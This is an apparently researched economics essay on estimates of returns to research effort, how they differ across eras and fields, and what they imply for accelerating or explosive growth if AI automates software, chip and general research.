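AI companies expanded their computing power and their staff at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's growth from 2022 at about 2.3-fold a year for staff and 3.7-fold for spending on computing, while efficiency roughly tripled. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead gave computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research costs:

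r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 0.95

Including computing power moves the estimate of r from above 1 to just below it. This version of r applies when staff and computing power grow together. If hardware stayed fixed and only the number of AI researchers grew, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would cut r to about a third of its value, putting all their estimates below 1. The size of the correction depends on how well research labour can replace computing power.

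Some efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in small runs and ten times as efficient in very large ones. If companies then move to very large runs, measured efficiency rises another fivefold without any new ideas. Crediting this gain to research makes the estimate of r too high.

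Scale dependence could have a large effect on estimates of r. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. Excluding them leaves a factor of about 2.6, which is why the lowest estimate of r in the earlier table is 0.1. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a company that already trains very large models, because the company would immediately get the full large-scale benefit of a new method.

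Staff numbers add further uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.6 if staff doubles and 1 if it triples. These headcounts also include people who don't do research. If companies hired sales and support staff faster than researchers, research effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher.

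The growth rates also cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues take their rate of efficiency growth from models released between 2012 and 2023, but their staff figures cover 2022 to 2025. Headcount is becoming a less complete measure of research effort. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

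### Why a wide interval around 1 is a problem

The estimates of r for the US economy (0.32) and computer chips (5) could each be wrong by a factor of two and still be well away from 1. Estimates for AI software are so close to 1 that a much smaller error could change whether they imply that self-improving software speeds up or slows down.

To see how much this matters, suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 1, and efficiency first doubles after one month. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table compares the OpenAI estimate of 0.95 with Tadepalli's central estimate and the two ends of Tadepalli's interval:

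| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Outcome if the equation continues to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 133% longer | About 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | About 10 doublings in the first year |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | About 17 doublings in the first year, infinite after 23 months |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter | Infinite after 3 months |

The data are far too imprecise to distinguish between the two middle values of r, 0.95 and 1.07, yet efficiency after one year is about 100 times higher with 1.07. At the low end of the interval, efficiency improves roughly tenfold in the first year, while at the high end it grows so fast that the equation must fail within months.

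More precise data on efficiency would reduce this uncertainty the most. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 11% for knowing how fast research effort has grown.

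## Whether returns to research stay constant between economic eras

Kremer's calculation from world population gives returns to research, r, of 2, while the usual estimate for the modern US economy is 0.32. Most of this sixfold gap comes from how the two calculations count research effort. If the whole gap were a real fall in returns, an estimate from one era couldn't safely be used in another.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

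Kremer divided productivity growth of 2% a year by population growth of 1% a year. Bloom and colleagues compared slower productivity growth with much faster growth in research effort. Changing one number at a time shows how much each difference matters:

| Figures used | Productivity growth | Growth in effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Kremer | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Productivity from Bloom and colleagues, effort from Kremer | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 |
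| Both from Bloom and colleagues | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.35 |

The measure of effort reduces r by a factor of 4.3, and the measure of productivity reduces it by a factor of 1.3. The remaining difference between 0.35 and 0.32 comes from the method of calculation.

Even within a single dataset, r depends on how research effort is measured. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, find that the stock of ideas grew by 1.61% a year between 1950 and 2007, while the number of researchers grew by 4.2%, which gives an r of 0.38. Their figures imply that population grew by about 1.1% a year, so r would be about 1.5 if population were the measure of effort.

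Population is a poor measure of research effort for this period because a growing share of people did research. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that US investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1% of national output in the 1930s to more than 6% in recent years. Population works as a measure for earlier periods only if the share of people looking for ideas stayed roughly constant.

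Official statistics may also exaggerate how fast research effort has grown. Jones points out that they usually leave out the work of starting a new firm, and that most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of US workers. If people did a lot of uncounted research before companies set up laboratories, the true increase in effort was smaller. Estimating r requires knowing this increase as well as the contribution of ideas to growth. Suppose ideas contribute 1% a year. Then r is one third if true effort grew by 3% a year, but 1 if it grew by 1%, in line with the labour force.

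### Estimates across eras and fields

The main estimates differ in what they count as effort as well as in period and subject:

| Subject | Period | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (Kremer) | 1 million BC to 1990, plus modern growth rates | Population | 2 |
| World output (Roodman) | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Output spent on research | 1.25 |
| US economy (Roodman) | 1930–2015 | Output spent on research | 0.25 |
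| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1930–2015 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 |
| US economy (Ekerdt and Wu) | 1960–2017 | Researchers, adjusted for ability | 1.08 |
| Crop seeds (Bloom and colleagues) | 1969–2009 | Research spending divided by wages | 0.14–0.40 |
| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | 5 |
| Stockfish chess engine (Erdil and colleagues) | From 2013 | Tests of new versions | 0.83 |

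Roodman's two estimates are the best comparison between eras because he measured effort the same way for both. They still differ by a factor of five. However, the long-run estimate comes from fitting a curve to world output and the modern one from research data, so the difference may partly reflect the methods.

Estimates for different fields in the same decades vary even more. The r for chips is about 35 times the lowest r for crops, although part of this gap comes from measuring chips by transistor counts and crops by harvests. If fields really differ this much, the r of a whole economy can change even when no single field's r does. Suppose an economy has only two industries, farming with an r of 0.2 and electronics with an r of 5, and research effort grows by 4% a year in both. If electronics makes up 5% of output, overall productivity grows by about 1.8% a year and the economy's r is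 0.44. If electronics makes up 10%, the economy's r is 0.68.

Comparisons between regions give higher values than the national data. Jones cites estimates of 0.7 to 1.3 based on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920. He suggests these estimates may be higher because workers and firms move between regions, which raises productivity in one region at the expense of another.

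### Whether modern returns could have produced ancient growth

Figures from Kremer and from Bloom and colleagues can be used to check whether the modern r is compatible with accelerating growth in the past, though neither source did this. In a Malthusian economy, population growth accelerates only if r is larger than land's share of output, so an r of 0.32 is compatible with acceleration only if land's share is below 0.32.

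The table gives the exponent that links population growth to population size, with λ (the returns to simultaneous effort) set to 1. Growth accelerates when the exponent is positive.

| Land's share of output | Exponent if r = 0.32 | Exponent if r = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | −1.17 | 0.35 |

With a land share of 0.1, modern returns fit the population record reasonably well. They give an exponent of 0.69, between Roodman's estimate of about 0.5 and Kremer's of about 1. A λ of 0.73 and a β of 2.3 would match Roodman's exponent exactly while keeping r at 0.32. Both values are plausible, so returns need not differ between the two eras.

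With a land share of one third, growth would instead have slowed very slightly. The share of 0.7 is based on Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of how much English wages rose after the Black Death. With a share that high, modern returns of 0.32 would have slowed growth sharply. But 0.7 may overstate the long-run importance of land, because plague survivors also had more tools and animals per person, an advantage that would have faded as the tools wore out and the animals died.

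The right-hand column uses Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, which corrects for the declining average ability of researchers. If the share of people looking for ideas was constant in the Malthusian period, there is no reason to think their average ability fell, so the corrected r is the better one to apply to that period. It produces acceleration at all three land shares. With the effort data of Bloom and colleagues, however, the corrected r is only about 0.5, which is enough for acceleration at a land share of one third but not at 0.7.

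The check works only if r and the threshold are in the same units. In Kremer's model, A multiplies the whole of output, which matches the productivity data behind the estimate of 0.32. If A instead measures the efficiency of labour, the same estimate becomes 0.48. The threshold also rises, to 0.5 if labour's share is two thirds, so comparing 0.48 with a land share of one third would wrongly suggest that growth accelerates. The 0.38 from Fernald and Jones also refers to labour efficiency. It corresponds to about 0.25 in Kremer's units, so growth would accelerate only if land's share were below one quarter.

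### Constant returns and a broken link

Davidson's explanation of modern growth, in which higher output raises wages instead of leading to larger families, doesn't require returns to research to have changed. If output per person doubles and a country keeps spending the same share of output on research, its research budget doubles, but so does the cost of each researcher, so it can employ only as many as before. With a constant share of spending, research effort then grows only as fast as population, and the λ and β that once produced acceleration now produce steady growth.

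Recent US data are roughly consistent with constant returns. In the figures Jones presents, research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. Productivity in the private business sector grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022. The ratio of productivity growth to research growth fell only from 0.34 to 0.29. In manufacturing, productivity growth fell much further, from 1.6% to 0.4% a year, which is harder to explain by slower research growth alone.

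The broken link explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s to population. The rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 points, and most of the rest came from more education, more people in work and less discrimination in hiring. All of these changes must eventually end. If returns have been constant, modern growth has been steady partly by coincidence, because several temporary sources of growth happened to add up to about the same total for decades.

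Kremer also mentions the possibility that something other than invention, such as a scarce physical input, now limits growth. If so, ideas might be no harder to find than before, and dividing productivity growth by research effort would underestimate the returns to research.

### Breaks in the population record

If returns or incentives changed at a particular time, the relationship between population and its growth rate should have changed too. Kremer looked for such breaks with Chow tests, which fit separate lines to the data before and after a chosen date and check whether they fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain.

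| Possible break | Evidence for a break | No clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BC | When every period counts equally | When longer periods get more weight |
| 1800 | When the data end in 1960 | When the data continue to 1990 |
| 1970 | When every period counts equally | When longer periods get more weight |

The possible break at 200 BC appears because population grew faster before that date than its size alone would predict. Kremer suggests this happened because people were still settling new land or because human biology was still evolving, neither of which his model includes. He also warns that it is easier to find a break by chance when the date isn't chosen in advance.

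The result for 1800 depends on whether the sample includes the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s. Including it probably hides the break, because the slow growth at the end offsets the unusually fast growth before it. Kremer thinks a real change around 1800 is plausible. Social and economic changes may have made each person more productive at research, or related inventions may have made one another easier to discover.

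Neither explanation requires a lasting change in r. Research could become more productive because θ, the scale factor in the idea production function, rises while λ and β stay the same. The slope of the population regression also depends on land's share, so a fall in that share from one third to one quarter would raise the slope by a third even if research had not changed.

When Kremer weighted longer periods more heavily, he also found no sign in his other checks that the relationship had changed. But with only 37 observations, many of them rough estimates, these tests could easily miss a real break. The results are therefore consistent with constant returns but provide little evidence for them.

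### Incentives to invent

In the model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001), people produce ideas and ideas support more people, as in Kremer's model, but inventors also receive a share of output that can change over time. Better property rights raise this share, which strengthens the incentive to invent and draws more people into research. In Jones's simulation, the increase in this share was the most important factor in the transition to modern growth.

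Because growth leads to faster growth, a change in incentives can move the date of industrialisation by centuries. For example, if population is growing by 0.1% a year in Kremer's simple model, it will become infinite in 1,000 years. If better rewards double the share of people looking for ideas, growth rises to 0.2% a year and population becomes infinite in 500 years.

In this account, r can be the same before and after industrialisation, but the amount of research each population does changes. An economist who measures effort by population would wrongly conclude that research had become more productive.

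The start of English productivity growth, which Bouscasse and colleagues date to around 1600, may reflect a change in returns to research. England could use foreign ideas, but the world population producing them rose by only about half between 1300 and 1600 in Kremer's data. If λ is 1, that increase would raise growth by half, for instance from 0.4% to 0.6% per decade. Even the low end of the estimated range for growth after 1600 is 1% per decade, so a larger world population can't explain the faster growth by itself.

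### Education as a source of new ideas

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) adds education to the feedback between population and technology. In its model, as in Kremer's, a larger population speeds up technological progress. Faster progress makes schooling more valuable, because children can no longer learn everything they need by watching their parents. Once progress is fast enough, parents begin to invest in education, and better-educated people produce still faster progress.

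In Kremer's model, births fall once people are rich enough. Galor and Weil instead attribute the fall to the speed of technological change, which leads parents to have fewer children and educate each one more. At first, better technology also lets families afford more children, so population growth rises before it falls. This matches European history, where population growth was about two thirds as large as output growth from 1500 to 1820, but only 20% as large from 1929 to 1990.

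The timing of schooling in England and Wales is also broadly consistent with the model. People born between 1801 and 1805 received 2.3 years of schooling on average, compared with 9.1 years for those born between 1897 and 1906. This increase came too late to explain why productivity growth began around 1600, but it could help explain why growth continued after births began to fall.

A rough calculation suggests that schooling alone had a moderate effect on research effort. If each year of schooling makes a person 6% more productive, which is about its usual effect on wages, the extra 6.8 years raise productivity by about half. This adds about 0.4% a year to effective effort over the century. The effect on invention could be larger, since some scientific work is impossible without advanced training.

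Estimates based on this model would also need converting before comparison with the others, because Galor and Weil define A as a multiplier of land, not of total output. If land's share is one third, a 1% rise in total productivity is equivalent to a 3% rise in their A, so an r of 0.32 becomes 0.96. In these units, the threshold for accelerating population growth is always 1.

### An idea production function that changes shape

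Returns could also change because of technology itself. Fernald and Jones point out that steady growth requires a constant β, but that this assumption may not be realistic. They describe three ways the past could be a poor guide. New ideas could start to become easier to find, come in waves as major new technologies emerge and are exhausted, or run out.

Jones suggests that the arrival of a new general-purpose technology every few decades, such as electricity or semiconductors, may have kept US growth steady at near 2% a year. If so, estimates of β would be high for periods when researchers were exhausting an old technology and low for periods when a new one had just appeared. Kelly and colleagues found three waves of breakthrough patents, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that the waves kept overall growth steady.

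If technology has a limit, estimates of returns made far from it can greatly overstate returns near it. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the fraction of possible progress that remains. When A is at half its maximum, a 1% rise in A lowers the growth rate by about 1%, so β is 1. At nine tenths of the maximum, β is 9. With λ at 1, the same equation therefore gives an r of 1 at the first point and 0.11 at the second.

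Jones (2023), in *How I Work and Other Random Points*, relates the difficulty of finding ideas to how rare the best ones are. In this model, each attempt at research produces an idea of random quality, and A is the quality of the best one so far. If ideas twice as good are always eight times as rare, researchers need eight times as many attempts to double A, and r stays at one third.

In many familiar distributions, including the bell curve, the best ideas become rare more quickly than this. With an exponential distribution, the quality of the best idea grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. A 1% increase in attempts raises A by about 0.14% after a thousand attempts, but by only 0.07% after a million. Returns therefore fall steadily, even though the distribution of ideas stays the same.

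Growth could still be steady if researchers find ideas by combining existing ones. With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Jones shows that steady percentage growth in the number of ingredients can produce steady growth in A, even if the quality of recipes follows a bell curve. A stable r in past data is therefore compatible with very different assumptions about the ideas still to be found.

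The explanation is also hard to test, because if β can vary freely with A, some pattern of variation will fit almost any history of growth and research effort.

### What evidence could separate the explanations

Better estimates of research effort before the 1930s would help most in determining whether returns to research stayed constant. If the number of people trying to improve technology was growing much faster than population in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, constant returns combined with better incentives or more education could explain why growth sped up. If that number grew only as fast as population, research probably became more productive. Records of engineers, instrument makers and scientific societies might provide a partial count, though they would miss farmers and craftsmen who improved their own methods.

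Comparing places with similar technology could separate changes in incentives from changes in the shape of the idea production function. If better rewards for inventors matter most, progress should speed up after a reform, even if technology is no more advanced there than in places without one. If the level of technology matters most, progress in a field should slow down at about the same level everywhere, whatever the local laws. Both patterns are hard to observe because ideas spread between countries, so a country can benefit from reforms elsewhere.

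A shrinking research workforce would provide another test, though a slow one. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a constant rate, productivity approaches a fixed limit, which depends on β. Suppose λ is 1, productivity is growing by 1% a year and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1% a year. Productivity eventually ends up 59% higher than at the start if β is 3, close to the modern estimate, and 125% higher if β is 0.5, which gives Kremer's r of 2. After 30 years, however, the gains would be 21% and 28%, and ordinary fluctuations in productivity could hide a difference that small.

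## What happens to growth when machines do the research

Higher output no longer produces more researchers, so research effort today can grow only with the population and the share of people who do research. Growth therefore settles at a steady rate whether r, the returns to research effort, is 0.3 or 3.

A machine that could do research would cost as much as its chips, electricity and maintenance. Unlike a human researcher's wage, that cost doesn't have to rise with people's incomes. An economy with twice the output could therefore pay for twice as many machine researchers, and their discoveries would raise output again. This would restore the feedback that operated when higher output supported more people. Whether growth speeds up or slows down would then depend partly on r.

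### The condition for accelerating growth

Suppose machines can do every job, in production as well as in research. Output then depends on technology, A, and on the stock of machines, M, which includes both ordinary capital and machine workers. It also depends on inputs such as land that nobody can multiply. If the amount of these fixed inputs is set to 1, then:

output = A · M^(1−s)

Here s is the fixed-factor share, the share of output due to the fixed inputs. The economy spends one constant fraction of its output on new machines and another on research. If λ is 1 and machines don't wear out, M is the running total of past investment, and A^β grows in proportion to the running total of past research. The same output pays for both, so in the long run M and A^β grow at the same rate. So when M grows by 1%, A grows by r%.

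A 1% increase in machines thus raises output by (1 − s)% directly and by another r% through better technology. Growth accelerates if the total is more than 1%:

r + (1 − s) > 1, which is the same as r > s

If r is above s, output rises faster than the stock of machines. Each machine then supports more investment, so the stock grows faster. If r is below s, output per machine falls and growth slows. Other values of λ change the pace of growth but not the threshold.

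Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the same condition in different notation and apply it to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r for the US economy, 0.32. For growth to accelerate at that value, capital and machine labour need a combined share of output above 0.68, so fixed inputs could account for almost a third of output without preventing acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this condition easy to meet because empirical estimates of the combined returns to labour and capital are well above 0.68.

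The condition has the same form as the one for Kremer's Malthusian economy, where r had to exceed land's share. In both cases, higher output leads to a proportional increase in the number of workers, and only the fixed inputs hold growth back. Self-improving AI software on fixed hardware is the extreme case because only ideas can increase, so s is 1 and r has to exceed 1.

If fixed inputs receive a tenth of output, even the lowest estimate for crop seeds, 0.14, exceeds the threshold. The wide disagreement about r therefore matters less for a fully automated economy than for software alone. It matters more if machines do the research while people still do the rest of the work, because human labour is then also a fixed input and its share of output raises the threshold to at least two thirds. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 1.08 exceeds that threshold, but an r of 0.32 does not. In Cold Takes,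 Karnofsky suggests that automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth, but in this simple model that requires returns well above the usual US estimate.

### From automated tasks to explosive growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the modern version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Trammell, one of two economists who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, called it the best economics paper published on the subject to date. The paper treats AI as the latest stage in the long process of machines taking over tasks one after another. Automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a time. Faster growth lasts only if new tasks keep being automated or machines eventually do everything. If AI also automates research, growth can rise permanently or even reach a singularity, but only under certain conditions.

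The main obstacle is that some essential tasks may remain hard to improve. Benjamin Jones's *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* illustrates this with farming. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But as farming became more productive, food became cheaper and agriculture shrank from about half of US output to a couple of per cent, so further improvements in farming add little to overall growth. Jones expects the same to happen with AI unless it can do nearly everything, so the assumption of full automation matters at least as much as the value of r.

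Davidson connected this work with the record of economic growth over the past 10,000 years. If AI systems could replace workers, higher output would again lead to more labour, so he expects growth to accelerate as it did before about 1880. He reached a similar result from models that economists had designed to explain the steady growth since 1900. When he assumed that capital could replace labour, these models typically predicted explosive growth, which he defines as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years.

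Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this figure by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a chance of over one third that it would then cause explosive growth. The experts in a survey he cites were far more cautious. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although they weren't prompted to consider advanced AI.

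Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu distinguished three ways in which AI could produce explosive growth. The first is the feedback between output and ideas, which depends on r. The second is a rapid increase in the number of machine workers, which can produce fast growth even if technology doesn't improve. The third is a single large rise in output as AI takes over many tasks within a few years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also tightened Davidson's definition by requiring output to be 30% above its highest previous level, so that recovery from a disaster wouldn't count.

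### Knife edges, spillovers and demand

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that these forecasts follow trivially from fragile assumptions. He compares them to the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. If the exponent on capital is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Steady growth therefore depends on an exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

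The knife-edge objection is stronger against forecasts of steady growth than against forecasts of acceleration. In the automated economy, growth accelerates for any r above s and is steady only if the two are exactly equal. Davidson found that models throughout growth theory usually need one precise parameter value to produce constant growth. Korinek adds in *Comments on GWP Growth* that every theory with predictive power restricts what can happen, so theories should be judged by whether their restrictions fit the evidence. The knife edge also matters less in practice than it seems to, because if r is only just above s, growth accelerates too slowly to notice for many decades.

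Hammond also doubts that an economy can keep adding AI workers without running into diminishing returns. But an r of 0.32 already means steeply diminishing returns, since doubling research effort permanently raises technology by only about 25%. And in the model, capital grows along with the machine workers, so each one remains as well equipped as before. He also expects r to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, which would be a more serious problem. If r dropped below the fixed-factor share, growth would stop accelerating, and this could happen even if r was constant in the past.

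His third objection is about spillovers, the benefits that one firm's ideas bring to others. A better way to make pizza doesn't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. A pizzeria may have increasing returns even if the whole economy does not, especially if customers tire of pizza and new products divide up the research effort. Bloom and colleagues' estimate partly answers this objection because it compares research with productivity for the whole US economy. If ideas spread poorly between industries, that has already lowered the measured r of 0.32. This answer holds only if new products absorb research effort to the same extent in the future as in the past.

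Davidson considered a model by Pietro Peretto in which new firms absorb exactly enough research to keep growth steady. The model made him slightly more confident that growth could remain exponential. But it also implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if the government banned new firms. He found both implications implausible.

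Hammond's last main objection is that people can consume only so much. In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson points out that world output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people already consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, and doing so in 18 years would require growth of about 30% a year. Demand could therefore allow explosive growth for a time, though not indefinitely.

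The feedback between machines and ideas could also accelerate without explosive growth in official GWP figures. Korinek imagines people and AI systems living on two islands that trade with each other. The AI island's technology doubles every year, but AI services make up only a small part of what people buy, and AI demand makes energy more expensive, so human living standards rise only modestly.

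Physical limits would eventually stop any acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land. If land use grew in proportion to output, explosive growth of 30% a year would use up the hundredfold margin in less than 18 years. Limits could also start to matter earlier if scarce inputs become more expensive as machines multiply. With an r of 0.32, acceleration would end once fixed inputs received 32% of output, even if some land and energy remained unused.

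### What the long-run record adds

Checking whether r > s requires no ancient data. Anyone who accepts the model, the US estimate of r and a small fixed-factor share must conclude that full automation would make growth accelerate, whatever happened before 1700. Karnofsky comes close to the view that the long-run record therefore adds nothing to the argument. He writes that if better data showed that past growth hadn't accelerated smoothly, the theoretical case would still hold, though the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

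The record is still useful as a test of the model, because only the Malthusian period offers an example of output producing more researchers. Economists fitted the modern estimates of r to a period without that feedback, so those data can't show what happens when it is present. Erdil and Besiroglu count accelerating growth under Malthusian conditions among the successful predictions of semi-endogenous theory. This support is weak if growth jumped once around the Industrial Revolution, as *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* suggests it may have. The record also supports explosive growth only by making the same model more credible, so it isn't an independent argument.

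Davidson also takes the size of past increases in growth as a reason not to dismiss a future rise to 30% a year. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so growth has already increased tenfold twice, and a rise to 30% would be the third such increase. Benjamin Jones objects that these ratios depend on very uncertain early growth rates. If growth was once close to zero, the proportional increase since then is enormous, and the same reasoning would make any future rate seem possible. In his view, the record reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

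Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3%. The ratios are a reason not to rule out 30% growth in advance, but they don't show that it is likely.

History also provides some evidence of how often new limits on growth appear. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since farming began, and in that time one new limit emerged, which was slow population growth. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another limit would appear before growth rates rose another tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower, because they found no specific resource that seemed likely to run short so soon.

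We can't predict when the change will happen from the historical record, because the old feedback returns only once machines can replace people. Korinek makes this point about Davidson's argument and adds that the data show no clear sign of labour gradually becoming easier to replace over the past two centuries. A date extrapolated from past world output, such as Roodman's 2047, is therefore not a forecast of when AI will be able to do research.

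### Acceleration and speed

An economy can meet the condition for acceleration and still take centuries to grow quickly. In the model with λ equal to 1, a 1% increase in machines raises output by (r + 1 − s)%. It also raises output per machine, and with it the growth rate, by (r − s)%. For each 1% rise in output, the growth rate therefore rises by B%, where:

B = (r − s) / (r + 1 − s)

This is the exponent B of the hyperbolic growth equation. With r at 0.32 and s at 0.1, B is 0.18, so each doubling of output takes about 12% less time than the one before. The table shows how long growth would take to reach 30% a year if the model continued to hold:

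| r | Fixed-factor share (s) | B | Years to reach 30%, starting from 3% growth | Years to reach 30%, starting from 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 170 | 70 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 280 | 120 |
| 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1,500 | 700 |
| 1.08 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 60 | 30 |

All four rows satisfy the condition, but the waiting times from 3% growth range from 60 to 1,500 years. The same rise would take about 55 years with the B of 0.55 that Roodman fitted to past world output. The modern US estimate of r thus supports acceleration in an automated economy, but a much slower one than the historical curve implies.

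The starting rate matters as much as B, and it depends on how cheaply the economy can make machine workers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a cost of about $15,000 per worker, based on the price of computing and a rough guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, in a version of their model with no technological progress and no fixed inputs, an economy that invests 20% of its output would grow explosively from the start, by about 30% a year, but its growth would not accelerate.

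If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is within the range of expert estimates, each machine worker would cost $150,000, and the same model gives growth of only about 6% a year. Physical work would also need robots, and an industrial welding robot alone cost around $100,000. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, enough to offset a tenfold difference in about eight years. The historical estimates of r don't include any of these costs.

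Growth also depends on how long automation takes. If full automation eventually multiplied output by 10,000, growth would average 36% a year if the change took 30 years, but only 12% if it took 80. Benjamin Jones expects delays because new technology requires new infrastructure, owners of old equipment resist change, and some experiments can't be hurried. If testing a theory required a larger particle collider, adding more AI researchers wouldn't remove the wait for it to be built.

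In the Malthusian economy, the feedback worked through births and the slow spread of new methods. Even if the condition held throughout, the first tenfold rise in growth in Roodman's data took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 500. Machines can multiply faster than people, but they must first be built. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

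## Models calibrated with returns for each sector

A single r for the whole economy hides large differences between the technologies that AI depends on. Better software lets the same computers run more AI workers, better chips provide more computing power for the same money, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues model these links together, with a separate r for each kind of research, and calculate how much automation would make growth superexponential. In their summary of the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones.

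### How the feedbacks combine

The model covers software research, chip research, general research on other technology, and the production of goods. In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. To see how the feedbacks work, suppose the supply of AI labour, measured in human-equivalent workers, rises by 1%.

Effort in software research then rises by f%. This eventually makes AI software r·f% more efficient, so the same computers can run r·f% more AI workers. In chip research, the same steps raise the computing power that each dollar buys.

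In goods production, labour input rises by f%, and output rises by the same percentage once the capital stock has caught up. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it buys f% more of them. General research also raises output by improving total factor productivity. A 1% improvement eventually raises output by more than 1%, because part of the extra output is invested in more capital. If labour receives 60% of income, output eventually rises by 1/0.6, or about 1.7%.

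Growth accelerates if the four effects together raise the supply of AI labour by more than the original 1%:

f(goods) + r · f(software) + r · f(chips) + r · f(general) / labour share > 1

Each r is the value for the sector that follows it. Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. The values for chips and general research match Bloom and colleagues' estimates, and the one for software is near the middle of the published range. The table shows how much each sector would contribute if AI did all of its tasks:

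| Sector | r | Contribution at full automation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods production | none | 1 | 13% |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 66% |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 7% |

The contributions add up to 7.53, so if AI does the same fraction of tasks in every sector, that fraction has to exceed 1/7.53, or about 13%. If AI works only in software and chip research, it has to do 17% of the tasks there. In chip research alone, 20% is enough. In software research alone, AI has to do about 100% of the tasks, because an r of 1 is exactly on the threshold.

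Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long the acceleration would take, using recent trends in AI progress:

| Automation | Left-hand side of the condition | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

Full automation of software research leads to the earliest singularity, even though 20% automation everywhere exceeds the threshold by more. The threshold determines only whether growth accelerates, while the date also depends on how fast each technology is already improving. AI software improves much faster than the rest of the economy, so a feedback loop that runs mainly through software leads to a singularity sooner. This also helps explain why these dates are much earlier than in the model with a single r for the whole economy, where acceleration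 took decades or centuries.

### How much each estimate matters

The thresholds in the next table come from putting other values into the condition, one at a time. They are new calculations, not Davidson and colleagues' results.

| Value changed | Every sector | Software and chips | Chips only | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Software r = 0.45 | 14% | 18% | 20% | impossible |
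| Software r = 1.2 | 13% | 16% | 20% | 83% |
| Software r = 1.8 | 12% | 15% | 20% | 56% |
| Chip r = 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 100% |
| Chip r = 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
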